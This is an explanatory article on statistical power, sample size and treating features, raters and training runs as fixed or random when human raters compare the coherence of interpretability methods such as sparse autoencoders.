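# Statistical power and sample size when comparing interpretability methods with human raters

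## What a human comparison of interpretability methods measures

Interpretability research tries to describe what happens inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. Much of this work studies features. A feature is one unit, direction or topic that a method extracts from a model, and researchers hope it stands for one recognisable thing. Some papers call features latents, units or neurons. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found one feature that responds to text about pets and another that responds inside questions starting with "Which".

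Different methods extract different features from the same model, which raises the question of whose features make more sense. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a method that many recent studies examine. A language model represents each piece of its input, at a given layer, as a list $h$ of $D$ numbers called activations. As *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out, the autoencoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$ and then rebuilds $h$ from it:

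$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while allowing only a few entries of $z$ to be nonzero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and researchers interpret it by collecting the inputs on which it is largest. Methods differ in their choice of $f$ or in how they enforce sparsity. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies of such autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that differences in design, evaluation goals and experimental settings make it hard to say how well they work.

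Training does not guarantee that the inputs that activate a feature have anything in common for a human reader, and no answer key exists to check them against, so researchers use human raters. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, call human evaluation the gold standard and accept language-model judges only to the extent that their judgments correlate strongly with people's. The raters measure coherence, which Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, describe as a reader's sense that a set of terms together points to an identifiable category. Coherence does not show that the network uses the feature for anything. Lamsiyah and colleagues assess the evidence on that separately.

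### Three rating tasks

The intruder test comes from work on topic models, programs that sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word with a low probability in that topic. The intruder also had a high probability in some other topic, so that raters couldn't spot it merely because it was rare. Each rater, a paid online worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw the six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. Most people pick apple from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. When the words share no clear theme, as with car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, raters can only guess, and they have a one in six chance of being right.

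Eight workers judged each set, and the topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder. Workers can agree with one another and the topic can still score low, so a low score does not always mean that they were guessing. One topic from New York Times articles contained committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis, and seven of the eight workers chose taxis, which the model had placed in the topic.

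Features of a language model respond to stretches of text, so Paulo and Belrose replaced the words with excerpts of 32 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each trial has five excerpts. Four activate the feature being tested, and the fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one. They highlighted the activating tokens in the four genuine excerpts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder, since raters could otherwise identify it by its lack of highlights. Guessing gives 20% accuracy. They did the trials themselves on 56 features, typically with 10 to 20 trials each, and averaged 65%.

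How an intruder test is built can change its scores. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a five-item intruder test to a protein model, with a language model as judge. The judge's accuracy was 0.28 when the intruder came first in the list and 0.40 when it came last. Placing the intruder at random spreads this position effect evenly across the methods being compared. Word frequency may also reveal the intruder. In the five-word version of their test, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (*When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, 2026) matched the intruder's frequency to that of the four topic words.

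For vision models, researchers often prefer a two-choice test. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) shows the rater 18 reference images, nine that activate the feature strongly and nine from the opposite end of its range. The rater then picks which of two new images activates the feature more strongly, so guessing yields 50% accuracy. People were right about 80% of the time when the pair consisted of the two most extreme images, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers drew the pair from slightly less extreme images. Because accuracy depends on both the feature and the difficulty of the trials, two methods are comparable only if their trials are constructed the same way. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) reports a recent variant in which online participants match clusters of 24 images.

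In direct rating, the rater looks at examples of what activates a feature and judges it on an ordinal scale, whose steps have an order but no fixed size. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, had raters answer Yes, Maybe or No to whether a feature was interpretable, without knowing which of two autoencoder types it came from. They counted the answers as 2, 1 and 0, which treats the step from No to Maybe as equal to the step from Maybe to Yes. The newer type scored 0.13 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and the researchers declined to call either type better. Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) instead rated features from 0 to 100.

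These tasks can rank the same models differently. Hoyle and colleagues gave raters topics from the same three models in both an intruder test and a three-point rating task. A neural model called D-VAE did better on the intruder test, but a much older classical model received better ratings. Percentages from different tasks also can't be compared directly. If a rater either recognises the answer or guesses evenly among the options, 65% accuracy means recognition in 56% of trials with five options, but in only 30% of trials with two.

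### From single answers to a method score

Let $y_{it}$ be the outcome of trial $t$ on feature $i$: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the number on the scale for a direct rating. The feature score is the average over the $T$ trials that the feature received from all raters together. The method score is the average over the $F$ features that stand for the method:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_{it}, \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} s_i$$

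Zimmermann and colleagues, for instance, collected 30 responses per feature, so a feature with 24 correct responses scores 0.80. They compared nine models by averaging the scores of 84 features drawn from each. A comparison of methods A and B uses the observed difference $\bar{s}_A - \bar{s}_B$ to estimate the true difference $\delta$ between the method means. Four sources of error make this estimate differ from $\delta$.

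An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, but raters see only a few dozen, and scores vary a lot between features. In Paulo and Belrose's sample, a third of the features scored above 80% and one in seven scored below 30%, so a good method can score poorly if the sample happens to include too many of its weaker features. Zimmermann and colleagues also found considerable differences between features of the same model, but no large differences between models.

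*Raters.* Differences in skill between raters do little harm when everyone judges both methods. It is a bigger problem if raters tend to favour one method. In Hoyle and colleagues' study, the neural model D-VAE tended to produce esoteric topics. Raters reported knowing the words about 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. D-VAE's scores rose substantially when the researchers excluded answers from people who did not know the words. A panel with a more specialised vocabulary would presumably have ranked it higher.

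Outcomes vary from trial to trial even when the same rater judges the same feature, because some sets of examples are easier than others and some correct answers are lucky guesses. Running more trials per feature averages out this variation.

Training starts from random numbers, so training the same method again with a new random seed can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared runs that differed only in the seed. For one autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) adds that the features that fail to recur mostly respond to rare surface forms in the text. These findings don't show that average coherence changes from run to run, but a study with only one run per method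 can't rule it out, so its result may be specific to those runs.

Researchers can treat the features, raters and runs in a study as the only ones of interest (fixed) or as samples from a larger population (random). This choice determines which sources of variation count as error.

### Standard error, power and the minimum detectable difference

Kissane and colleagues' study provides realistic numbers for a first calculation. Two of the researchers together inspected 30 randomly chosen features from each of 14 autoencoders and decided whether each feature had a clear explanation. The share they judged interpretable ranged from 60% to 97%. The published 95% confidence intervals are wide. For the autoencoder at 60%, the interval is 40.6% to 77.3%.

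Now suppose that someone compares two methods in this way, with 30 features each, one yes-or-no verdict per feature, and about 65% of features judged interpretable. If the same person repeated the study with fresh features, the observed difference would come out differently each time. The standard error is the standard deviation of the result over such repetitions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for language-model benchmarks, where test questions play the part that features play here. For one method's share the standard error is

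$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{30}} \approx 0.087$$

and for the difference between two independent shares it is $\sqrt{0.087^2 + 0.087^2} \approx 0.123$, or about 12 percentage points.

A significance test compares the observed difference with this standard error. If the two methods were equally good, the difference would be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in only 5% of repetitions, and by convention researchers call a difference that large statistically significant. Here the threshold is $1.96 \times 0.123$, or about 24 percentage points, so to reach significance one method needs at least eight more interpretable features out of 30 than the other.

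Power is the probability that a study yields a significant difference when a difference of a stated size exists. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, list what it depends on: the test, the significance threshold, the true effect, the variance and the sample size. Suppose the true difference is exactly 24 points. Observed differences then scatter around 24, half of them fall short of the line, and the power is 50%. For 80% power, the usual target, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the line, because a normally distributed result falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean 20% of the time. That gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that the design detects with the chosen power:

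$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.123 \approx 0.35$$

A 35-point gap, from 48% to 83% interpretable features, is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 14 autoencoders that Kissane and colleagues inspected. If the true difference were 10 points, which would still matter to anyone choosing a method, this study would reach significance only about 13% of the time.

Recent papers still use samples of this size. *C²R* (2026) reports a human check with three annotators and 30 features, and in *From Input to Output* (2026) two researchers rated 40. Both used people to validate an automated score, which is less demanding than ranking two methods, so the arithmetic above doesn't show that their samples were too small. It would apply to a study that ranked methods with samples of this size.

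### An illustrative study

The calculations from here on use a hypothetical study, and all its numbers are assumptions. A research team has trained two sparse autoencoders, A and B, on the same language model and wants to know which has more coherent features. The team draws $F$ features from each and recruits $R$ raters, who together complete $T$ five-example intruder trials for each feature. Mean accuracy is 0.65, the human average that Paulo and Belrose measured.

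Two further assumptions describe the scatter. True feature scores, the accuracies that unlimited trials would reveal, have a standard deviation of $\sigma_F = 0.25$ within each autoencoder. Roughly two thirds of the features would then lie between 0.40 and 0.90. Single trials on the same feature vary around its true score with a variance of $\sigma_W^2 = 0.165$. Miller splits the variance of a benchmark score into the same two parts, one between questions and one within them. For a feature score based on $T$ independent trials the sum is

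$$\sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{T} = 0.0625 + \frac{0.165}{T}$$

With one trial per feature, this comes to 0.2275, which equals $0.65 \times 0.35$, the variance of a single yes-or-no verdict in the 30-feature example. With 15 trials, it falls to 0.0735. No number of trials brings it below 0.0625, because extra trials on the same features don't reduce the variance that comes from which features the team drew. Raters who lean towards A or B would add another term, as would differences in the average between training runs of each autoencoder.

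## Deciding what the result should generalise to

The same ratings can support claims of different breadth. Suppose raters in the illustrative study find the intruder more often for features from autoencoder A than for features from autoencoder B. The team could claim that the tested features of A are more coherent than those of B, that A's features in general are more coherent than B's, or that the method behind A yields more coherent features than the method behind B. A broader claim needs a larger standard error, because the result could have been different with other features or another training run. Psychologists who study language have argued about the same choice since the 1960s, but for words rather than features.

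### The language-as-fixed-effect argument

Many experiments on language compare two classes of word, such as nouns and verbs. In an example from *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013), the experimenter times participants as they decide whether each string of letters they see is an English word. Every participant responds to words from both classes, but each word belongs to only one class.

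Researchers used to test such a difference only against the variation between participants. Coleman objected in 1964 that the words are a sample too. The psychologist Herbert Clark took up the point in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). In *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (2008), Baayen, Davidson and Bates trace Clark's article back to Coleman's work.

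1. The researcher wants to say something about nouns and verbs, but the participants see only a few of each, perhaps 20.
2. Words within a class differ. People recognise some nouns quickly and others slowly, for reasons that have nothing to do with their being nouns. Even if the two classes were equally fast overall, two samples of 20 would have somewhat different averages.
3. All participants see the same 40 words. If the sampled nouns happen to be quick ones, they are quick for nearly everybody, and the accident looks like a consistent effect.
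4. A test against the variation between participants shows whether the difference would probably recur if new people saw the same 40 words. It is no evidence about 40 other words.
5. A claim about new people and new words therefore needs a standard error that includes both kinds of variation.

The fallacy is to treat the words as a fixed factor in the calculation and then draw a conclusion that requires treating them as a random factor.

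The same argument applies to interpretability, with features in place of words, methods in place of word classes and raters in place of participants. Each rater judges features from both methods, and each feature belongs to one method. If the team happens to draw several of method A's clearest features, nearly every rater will do better on A. Their agreement shows that A's sampled features are easier, but not that its thousands of unsampled features are.

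### How often two equal methods look different

We can calculate how much harm the fallacy does from the variances assumed for the illustrative study. Suppose the two autoencoders are equally good, so that $\delta = 0$. The team draws 20 features from each, and 40 raters complete one trial on every feature, which makes 800 trials per method. For simplicity, we assume that no rater favours either method.

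An analyst who treats these as 800 independent answers per method uses the variance of a single answer, 0.2275, and gets a standard error for the difference of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.2275}{800}} \approx 0.024$$

But the 40 trials on one feature all share that feature's true score. The actual standard error has to keep the variance between features apart from the variance between trials, and divide the variance between features by 20 only:

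$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.0625}{20} + \frac{0.165}{800}\right)} \approx 0.082$$

The analyst calls a difference significant when it exceeds $1.96 \times 0.024$, or about 4.7 percentage points, in either direction. That threshold is only 0.57 times the actual standard error. If the two methods are equally good and the estimated difference is normally distributed around zero, about 57% of such studies would report a significant difference, although the analyst believes the rate to be 5%.

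The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of raters, always with 20 features per method and with standard errors in percentage points.

| Raters | Trials per method | Standard error the analyst computes | Actual standard error | Studies that report a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 5% |
| 10 | 200 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 29% |
| 40 | 800 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 57% |
| 400 | 8,000 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 85% |

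With a single rater, each trial concerns a different feature, so the trials are independent and the test works as intended. Each additional rater adds 20 trials per method, and the computed standard error shrinks towards zero. The actual standard error can't fall below $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0625/20}$, or 7.9 points, because the features are still the same 20 for each method. Extra raters measure the gap between the two samples of features more precisely, but they don't reduce the part of that gap that is due to which features happened to be drawn. With enough raters, almost any gap between the samples will therefore appear statistically significant.

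The general relation is short. If $\rho$ is the share of single-trial variance that comes from differences between features, and $R$ raters each judge every feature once, then

$$\frac{\text{actual variance}}{\text{computed variance}} = 1 + (R-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_W^2} \approx 0.27$$

With 40 raters the factor is 11.7, so the 800 trials give about as much information as 68 trials on 68 different features. Increasing the number of raters to 400 multiplies the cost by ten and raises the equivalent number of trials from 68 to 72.

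Barr and colleagues give an everyday example of the same error. A pet-food maker tests two recipes for 28 days and records 56 meals, all eaten by the same seven cats. Because cats differ in their tastes, these meals are weaker evidence about cats in general than one meal from each of 56 cats would be.

Testing against the variation between raters, the practice Coleman and Clark criticised, does not help. The analyst subtracts each rater's accuracy on B from the same rater's accuracy on A and tests whether the 40 differences average zero. The chance effect of which items were drawn is the same in all 40 differences, so it adds nothing to the variation between raters but remains in the average. Under the same assumptions, just over 60% of studies would report a difference. That fits the simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976), which show false-positive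 rates at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases, or at least 50% when the intended rate is 5%.

When raters don't lean towards a method, the team can either average each feature's scores over its raters or give each rater different features. Averaging means comparing 20 feature scores with 20 others, which gives the correct standard error, and the difference then has to exceed roughly 16 points instead of 4.7. The second option relies on a point by Clark, which Baguley explains in *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* on the blog Psychological Statistics. The conventional analysis is correct if each person gets a different random sample of items, because differences between items then show up as differences between people. Such samples are easy to draw by computer from an autoencoder's thousands of features. If every rater in the example got 20 new features from each method,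 the 800 trials would cover 800 features and the actual standard error would be 2.4 points. However, with one trial per feature, the team would learn almost nothing about any single feature.

### Objections to treating items as random

Wike and Church argued in 1976 against treating items as random by default. One reason to doubt that default is that experimenters usually choose words to suit the experiment rather than at random, so it is unclear what population the words represent or why a formula for random samples should apply.

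The objection that materials are not drawn at random applies equally to people. Baayen and colleagues note that psychologists recruit whoever is available around their university and still treat participants as random, because they want to learn about language users everywhere. They also note that a language has too many possible words and sentences for any experiment to cover, so the materials have to be a sample of some kind. The objection is even weaker for features, because a trained autoencoder comes with a complete numbered list of them, and a team can draw from that list at random. If a team instead picks features that look promising, the objection holds, and no choice of test will fix the problem.

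Power is a more practical worry. Clark proposed a test, min F′, that allows for variation between participants and between items at once. Forster and Dickinson found that it is very conservative when items differ little, so it misses real differences more often than it needs to. But the features in Paulo and Belrose's sample differed a lot, so the test is probably rarely too strict here. Barr and colleagues also report that mixed models, which have largely replaced min F′, are not overly conservative when the analyst specifies them fully.

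Sometimes the items really are fixed. Baguley mentions applied research on one particular set of stimuli, and mass-produced goods such as chocolate bars, which hardly vary. Similarly, if engineers have built a monitoring tool on 12 features and want to know whether people can understand those 12, other features are irrelevant. A single stimulus can also be enough to refute a universal claim. For example, one feature that no rater can make sense of refutes the claim that every feature of an autoencoder is interpretable.

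Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, accepted Clark's argument but thought that researchers applied it too widely. They held that the ordinary test against participants is correct in many experiments, particularly when the experimenter controls the variation between items by matching (pairing each word in one class with a similar word in the other) or counterbalancing (using each item in both conditions, with different participants).

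Counterbalancing is impossible when comparing methods, because a feature that A learned is not a feature of B, but it is possible when comparing ways of presenting the same features, such as with and without highlights on the activating tokens. Half of the raters see a given feature with highlights and half see it without, so the feature's general difficulty cancels out. Differences between features in how much the highlights help do not cancel out. Raaijmakers discusses this complication in *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003), which considers counterbalanced designs where only some of the items show the effect. If highlights help with only a few features, the average benefit depends on how many of those features are in the sample, so features again have to be treated as a random effect.

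Features from two autoencoders can be matched, for example by pairing a feature of A that responds to text about pets with a feature of B that does the same. The true scores of paired features must be very highly correlated before the test against raters becomes safe. In the example with 20 features per method and 40 raters, a correlation of 0.5 lowers that test's false-positive rate from just over 60% to about 50%, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to about 20%. Analysing one difference score per pair avoids the problem and keeps the gain in precision from matching.

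The result of a matched study also generalises less widely. Baguley considers Raaijmakers and colleagues only partly right, because any design that restricts the items restricts the population to which the result extends. Two autoencoders may each have many features with no counterpart in the other. A comparison of matched pairs leaves these features out, and the methods may well differ most on them.

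After 1973, many researchers ran one test against the variation between participants and another against the variation between items, and accepted a result when both were significant. Raaijmakers and colleagues called this practice unfounded and contrary to what Clark had recommended. According to the lecture notes *Mixed-effects regression*, more than half of researchers misunderstood Clark.

Suppose the draw of features and the raters' leanings contribute equally to the variance of the observed difference, and trial noise is negligible. The test against raters leaves out the features' contribution, so its standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The test against features leaves out the raters' contribution, so its standard error is too small by the same factor. Both tests are significant when the difference exceeds $1.96/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.39$ actual standard errors, which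 happens in about 17% of studies of equal methods. Requiring both tests to be significant doesn't make up for the variance that each leaves out. The abstract reprinted in the *Corrigendum to "How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'"* (2006) also says that this double criterion produces a positive bias.

Slides by Schuurman (2011) give an example from a study of 48 sentences, in which people judged whether sentences were grammatical after exposure to either the identical sentence or one with a similar structure. The type of repetition had a significant effect in the test against participants and a marginally significant one in the test against items, but the effect was not significant in the combined test (p = 0.195).

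### Census or sample

Winter and Grice (2021), in *Independence and generalizability in linguistics*, say that whether to treat a factor as fixed or random depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. A linguist who compares particular dialects because those dialects are of interest can treat dialect as fixed. One who wants to make a statement about dialects in general has to treat it as random, even though the nature of dialects is the same in both studies and the data may be too.

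One way to decide whether a factor is random or fixed is to consider what another team could change if it repeated the study to check the claim. Anything the team could legitimately change, such as the features it draws or the seed it trains with, is random, and anything it would have to keep the same is fixed.

A topic model with 50 topics is small enough for raters to judge every one. That is a census. If the claim concerns this trained model and another one like it, no other topics exist that the study could have drawn, and differences between topics don't count as error. An autoencoder with 16,000 features is a different matter, since 100 rated features leave 15,900 that nobody has seen. For studies in between, the standard finite population correction multiplies the feature part of the variance, $\sigma_F^2/F$, by

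$$1 - \frac{F}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of features the trained model has. The factor is zero for all 50 topics out of 50, 0.2 for 40 out of 50, and 0.994 for 100 features out of 16,000. In other words, a sample from an autoencoder gets practically no credit for the share of the dictionary that it covers.

A census does not remove the other sources of error. Raters may lean towards one model, and trials remain noisy. It also stops being a census once the claim moves from the trained model to the method. Suppose two topic models have 50 topics each, and eight raters complete one intruder trial on every topic. With the variances of the illustrative study and no leaning among raters, the standard error for a claim about these two models is

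$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.165}{50 \times 8}} \approx 0.029$$

For a claim about the two methods the topics are a sample of what the methods could produce. If retraining yields essentially fresh topics, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.0625}{50} + \frac{0.165}{400}\right)} \approx 0.058$$

An observed difference of 7 points is 2.4 standard errors in the first calculation and 1.2 in the second. The same data would show that one trained model has more coherent topics than the other, but not whether its method is better.

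| Claim | Features | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 features in tool A are more coherent than the 12 in tool B | fixed | fixed |
| The 50 topics of this model are more coherent than the 50 of that one, all rated | fixed | fixed |
| This autoencoder's 16,000 features are more coherent than that one's, 100 of each rated | random | fixed |
| Method A yields more coherent features than method B | random | random |

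Raters are nearly always treated as a random factor, whichever row applies, because hardly anyone wants to know only what these particular people find coherent. Generalising to other raters is hard with a small panel. Winter and Grice plot 28 data points that come from four people, so the sample size for a claim about people is four. In Kissane and colleagues' study, two researchers did all the rating, so the result is strictly about how those two see the features. They may be typical of other researchers, but their ratings can't confirm it.

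### Training runs

A claim about a method covers more than any one trained instance of it, so the training run should be treated as a random factor. Paulo and Belrose found low overlap between seeds, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists instability across seeds among the challenges and failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

Low overlap does not make comparisons based on one run worthless, because individual features can come and go without much effect on a dictionary's average coherence. Suppose every new seed replaced all 16,000 features with independent draws from the same distribution of true scores. The averages of whole dictionaries would then have a standard deviation of only

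$$\frac{\sigma_F}{\sqrt{16{,}000}} = \frac{0.25}{126} \approx 0.002$$

or 0.2 percentage points. Averages would differ noticeably only if a seed affected many features together, for example if training sometimes ended in a solution with more incoherent features throughout. Measuring that takes coherence scores from several runs of the same method.

If run averages do vary, seeds alone could produce a large gap between two methods. If the standard deviation between runs of the same method were 3 points, a figure assumed for this example, the difference between one run of A and one run of B would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 3 \approx 4.2$ points from the seeds alone. The gap between the two dictionaries would then have to exceed about 8 points before seed luck became an unlikely explanation, even if raters had judged every feature in both without error. The team could not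 detect this problem from its own data, because with one run per method no analysis can separate the difference between runs from the difference between methods.

A study can include more runs without collecting more ratings. With 100 features per method and 15 trials per feature, the standard error of the difference would be 3.8 points if runs did not vary. With the assumed variation between runs, it is 5.7 points when all 100 features come from one run and 4.3 points when 20 come from each of five runs. The second design needs four more training runs per method but no more work from the raters. The analyst then has to treat the run as the unit, for instance by averaging the features within each run and comparing five averages with five others. This requires a larger multiplier than 1.96, because the analyst has to estimate the spread between runs from so few of them. The multiplier is 2.31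 with five runs per method and 4.30 with two. Two runs per method would reveal a very large difference between seeds but are too few for much else.

When full-size training is too expensive to repeat, a team could train several small autoencoders with each method and have a language model score thousands of their features. If the average score hardly differs between runs of the same method, variation between runs is less of a worry for the human comparison too. However, the small runs may not behave like the large ones, and the automated score may not reflect differences that people notice.

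A repetition might change more than the seed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits, the sub-networks that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour of a model. They resampled the input data 100 times, rerunning the search for the circuit each time, and also varied the search settings. Small changes in either led to very different circuits. Their numbers don't transfer to the coherence of features, but a comparison of autoencoders involves similar choices of language model, layer, training data and sparsity. A study of one or two language models can't support a claim that A beats B on language models in general, because that claim makes the language model a random factor. Such a study can instead treat the models as fixed and name them.

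One run per method supports a claim about the two dictionaries those runs produced, provided that the sample of features is large enough. Researchers studying a language model often use an autoencoder that somebody else has trained and released, so the coherence of that particular dictionary matters more to them than what another seed would have produced. Developers choosing a method for their next autoencoder will train with a new seed. For them, a result from one run of each method is a reason to try the better-scoring one, but the size of its advantage is still unknown.

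## Setting the difference worth detecting and estimating the variances

Once a team has decided which factors to treat as random, calculating a sample size also requires the smallest difference between the methods that the team wants to detect and the standard deviation of every random factor. The team chooses the difference but has to estimate the standard deviations from data, and interpretability studies have published few of them.

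### The smallest difference that would change a decision

The $\delta$ in a power calculation should be the smallest difference that would change a decision, regardless of the difference the team expects to find. Suppose autoencoder B costs more to train than A, and the team would pay for B only if its features scored at least 10 percentage points higher. Then $\delta$ is 10 points, even if the team expects a difference of 4.

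A difference in accuracy is easier to judge when converted into a number of readable features. Assume that raters score about 0.90 on a feature they can read and 0.20, the guessing rate, on one they can't. Each feature that becomes readable then gains 0.70, so a 10-point difference between the method means corresponds to one more readable feature in every seven. The team in the illustrative study decides that this is the smallest improvement that would justify switching and sets $\delta = 0.10$. The number of features needed is proportional to $1/\delta^2$, so a team that chose 5 points instead would need four times as many.

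The conversion depends on the task. In a two-choice test, where guessing yields 50%, the same change in one feature out of seven would raise mean accuracy by only about 6 points. On the 0-to-2 scale in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, changing one feature in 15 from No to Yes would produce the observed advantage of 0.13.

Earlier comparisons suggest that differences between similar methods are small. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters each judged a feature from each of 81 autoencoders of three types, and rated the three types as similarly interpretable. The vision models in Zimmermann and colleagues' study also had similar scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports small differences in automated scores between autoencoder types, with no consistent direction. A team that sets $\delta$ at 10 points may well find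 no significant difference. If the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude a 10-point advantage for B, the team can still decide to keep the cheaper method.

### What a standardised effect size leaves out

Power software often takes a standardised effect size instead of a difference in points. This is usually Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so a researcher with no data can choose "medium" and get a sample size.

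But $d$ depends on which standard deviation is in the denominator. The table shows this for the illustrative study, assuming that no rater favours either method.

| One data point is | Standard deviation | A 10-point difference as $d$ | A "medium" $d$ of 0.5 in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single answer | 0.48 | 0.21 | 24 |
| a feature's score from 15 trials | 0.27 | 0.37 | 14 |
| a rater's accuracy on A minus B, 20 features each | 0.13 | 0.78 | 6 |
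| a rater's accuracy on A minus B, 100 features each | 0.06 | 1.74 | 3 |

The same 10 points can thus look like a small effect or a huge one. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, found the same pattern in a reading experiment with 1,020 participants, who recognised words 16 milliseconds faster after briefly seeing a similar string of letters. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation from all sources of variation gives $d = 0.09$. Averaging each participant's times over 20 words first raises $d$ to 0.19, and averaging over all 420 words raises it to 0.87.

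The larger values come from averaging over items, so each holds only for a particular number of items, which in a comparison of methods are the features. If the team enters $d = 0.5$ for a test on raters' difference scores, the software returns a sample size of 34 raters but no number of features. The team could then show all 34 raters the same five features from each method, and the sampling of those features alone would give the observed difference a standard error of 16 points. Brysbaert and Stevens warn that software for designs with one random variable can mislead researchers whose designs have two. Entering $\delta$ in points and each variance separately makes the assumed number of features explicit.

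### How much features differ

The best available evidence on $\sigma_F$, the standard deviation of true scores between features, comes from Paulo and Belrose. They used 56 features, about 14 from each of four sparse autoencoders they trained on different layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. For each trial, they randomly picked one tenth of the feature's activation range and took all four genuine excerpts from it, so that raters saw both weak and strong activations. They mixed the features so that consecutive trials rarely used the same one, because a person, unlike a language model, remembers the previous trial.

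A few features received only eight trials instead of the usual 10 to 20. Accuracy averaged 78% on the strongest activations, compared with 65% overall.

A third of the features score above 80% and one in seven below 30%, which is enough for a rough estimate of the spread. If the lowest seventh average 0.15 and the top third 0.90, the midpoints of their ranges, the rest must average about 0.63 to give an overall mean of 0.65. Differences between the three groups then contribute 0.057 to the variance, and scatter within the groups adds about 0.013 if scores spread evenly over each range. The total variance of 0.070 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.26.

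Part of this spread is trial noise, which makes observed scores vary more than true scores do. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2020), in *Power Contours*, deal with the same problem for participants in psychology experiments. If $s$ is the observed standard deviation of the feature scores, their correction becomes

$$\sigma_F = \sqrt{s^2 - \frac{\sigma_W^2}{T}}$$

With $\sigma_W^2 = 0.165$ and 15 trials per feature, the noise term is $0.165/15 = 0.011$. Subtracting it from 0.070 leaves 0.059, so $\sigma_F$ is about 0.24. If the lowest group averaged 0.20 instead of 0.15, $\sigma_F$ would be 0.23. The illustrative study uses a rounded-up value of 0.25.

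The correction is small here, but with five trials per feature a true spread of 0.25 would look like 0.31. A team that forgets to subtract the noise and later adds $\sigma_W^2/T$ in its sample-size formula counts the noise twice. In one of Baker and colleagues' examples, which also has binary outcomes, 504 people each made 100 choices in a card game. The share of good choices had an observed standard deviation of 0.16 between people, and single choices had a standard deviation of 0.47. The correction lowers the spread between people only to 0.15, because 100 trials per person leave little noise to remove.

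For right-or-wrong answers, $\sigma_W$ needs no separate guess. A feature with true score $p$ has a trial variance of $p(1-p)$, and the average of this over features with mean $\mu$ is

$$\sigma_W^2 = \mu(1-\mu) - \sigma_F^2 = 0.2275 - 0.0625 = 0.165$$

A team that has the raw answers can skip even this step. It estimates the noise variance in each feature's score as $s_i(1-s_i)/(T-1)$ and subtracts the average of these estimates from $s^2$. Direct ratings don't allow this calculation, so the team has to measure $\sigma_W$ by having raters judge the same feature more than once, with new examples each time.

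The value of 0.25 may not carry over to other studies. Paulo and Belrose's features came from four layers, and differences between layers may account for some of the spread. A test with only the strongest activations would have a higher mean and therefore less trial noise. The spread can differ far more in other populations of features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores for 141 features of a protein model, with a language model as judge and a median of 42 trials per feature. Mean accuracy was 0.34, and only 17 features reached 0.5. If accuracy is normally distributed across features, these figures imply a $\sigma_F$ of about 0.11 after correcting for trial noise, less than half the value for SmolLM2.

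### What agreement between raters reveals

Paulo and Belrose also compared two human labellers on 40 features, with only three to five trials per feature, and found a correlation of 0.87 between their scores. This is surprisingly high. Suppose each labeller had seen four freshly drawn trials per feature. With the assumed variances, the expected correlation would be

$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_W^2/4} = \frac{0.0625}{0.0625 + 0.0413} \approx 0.60$$

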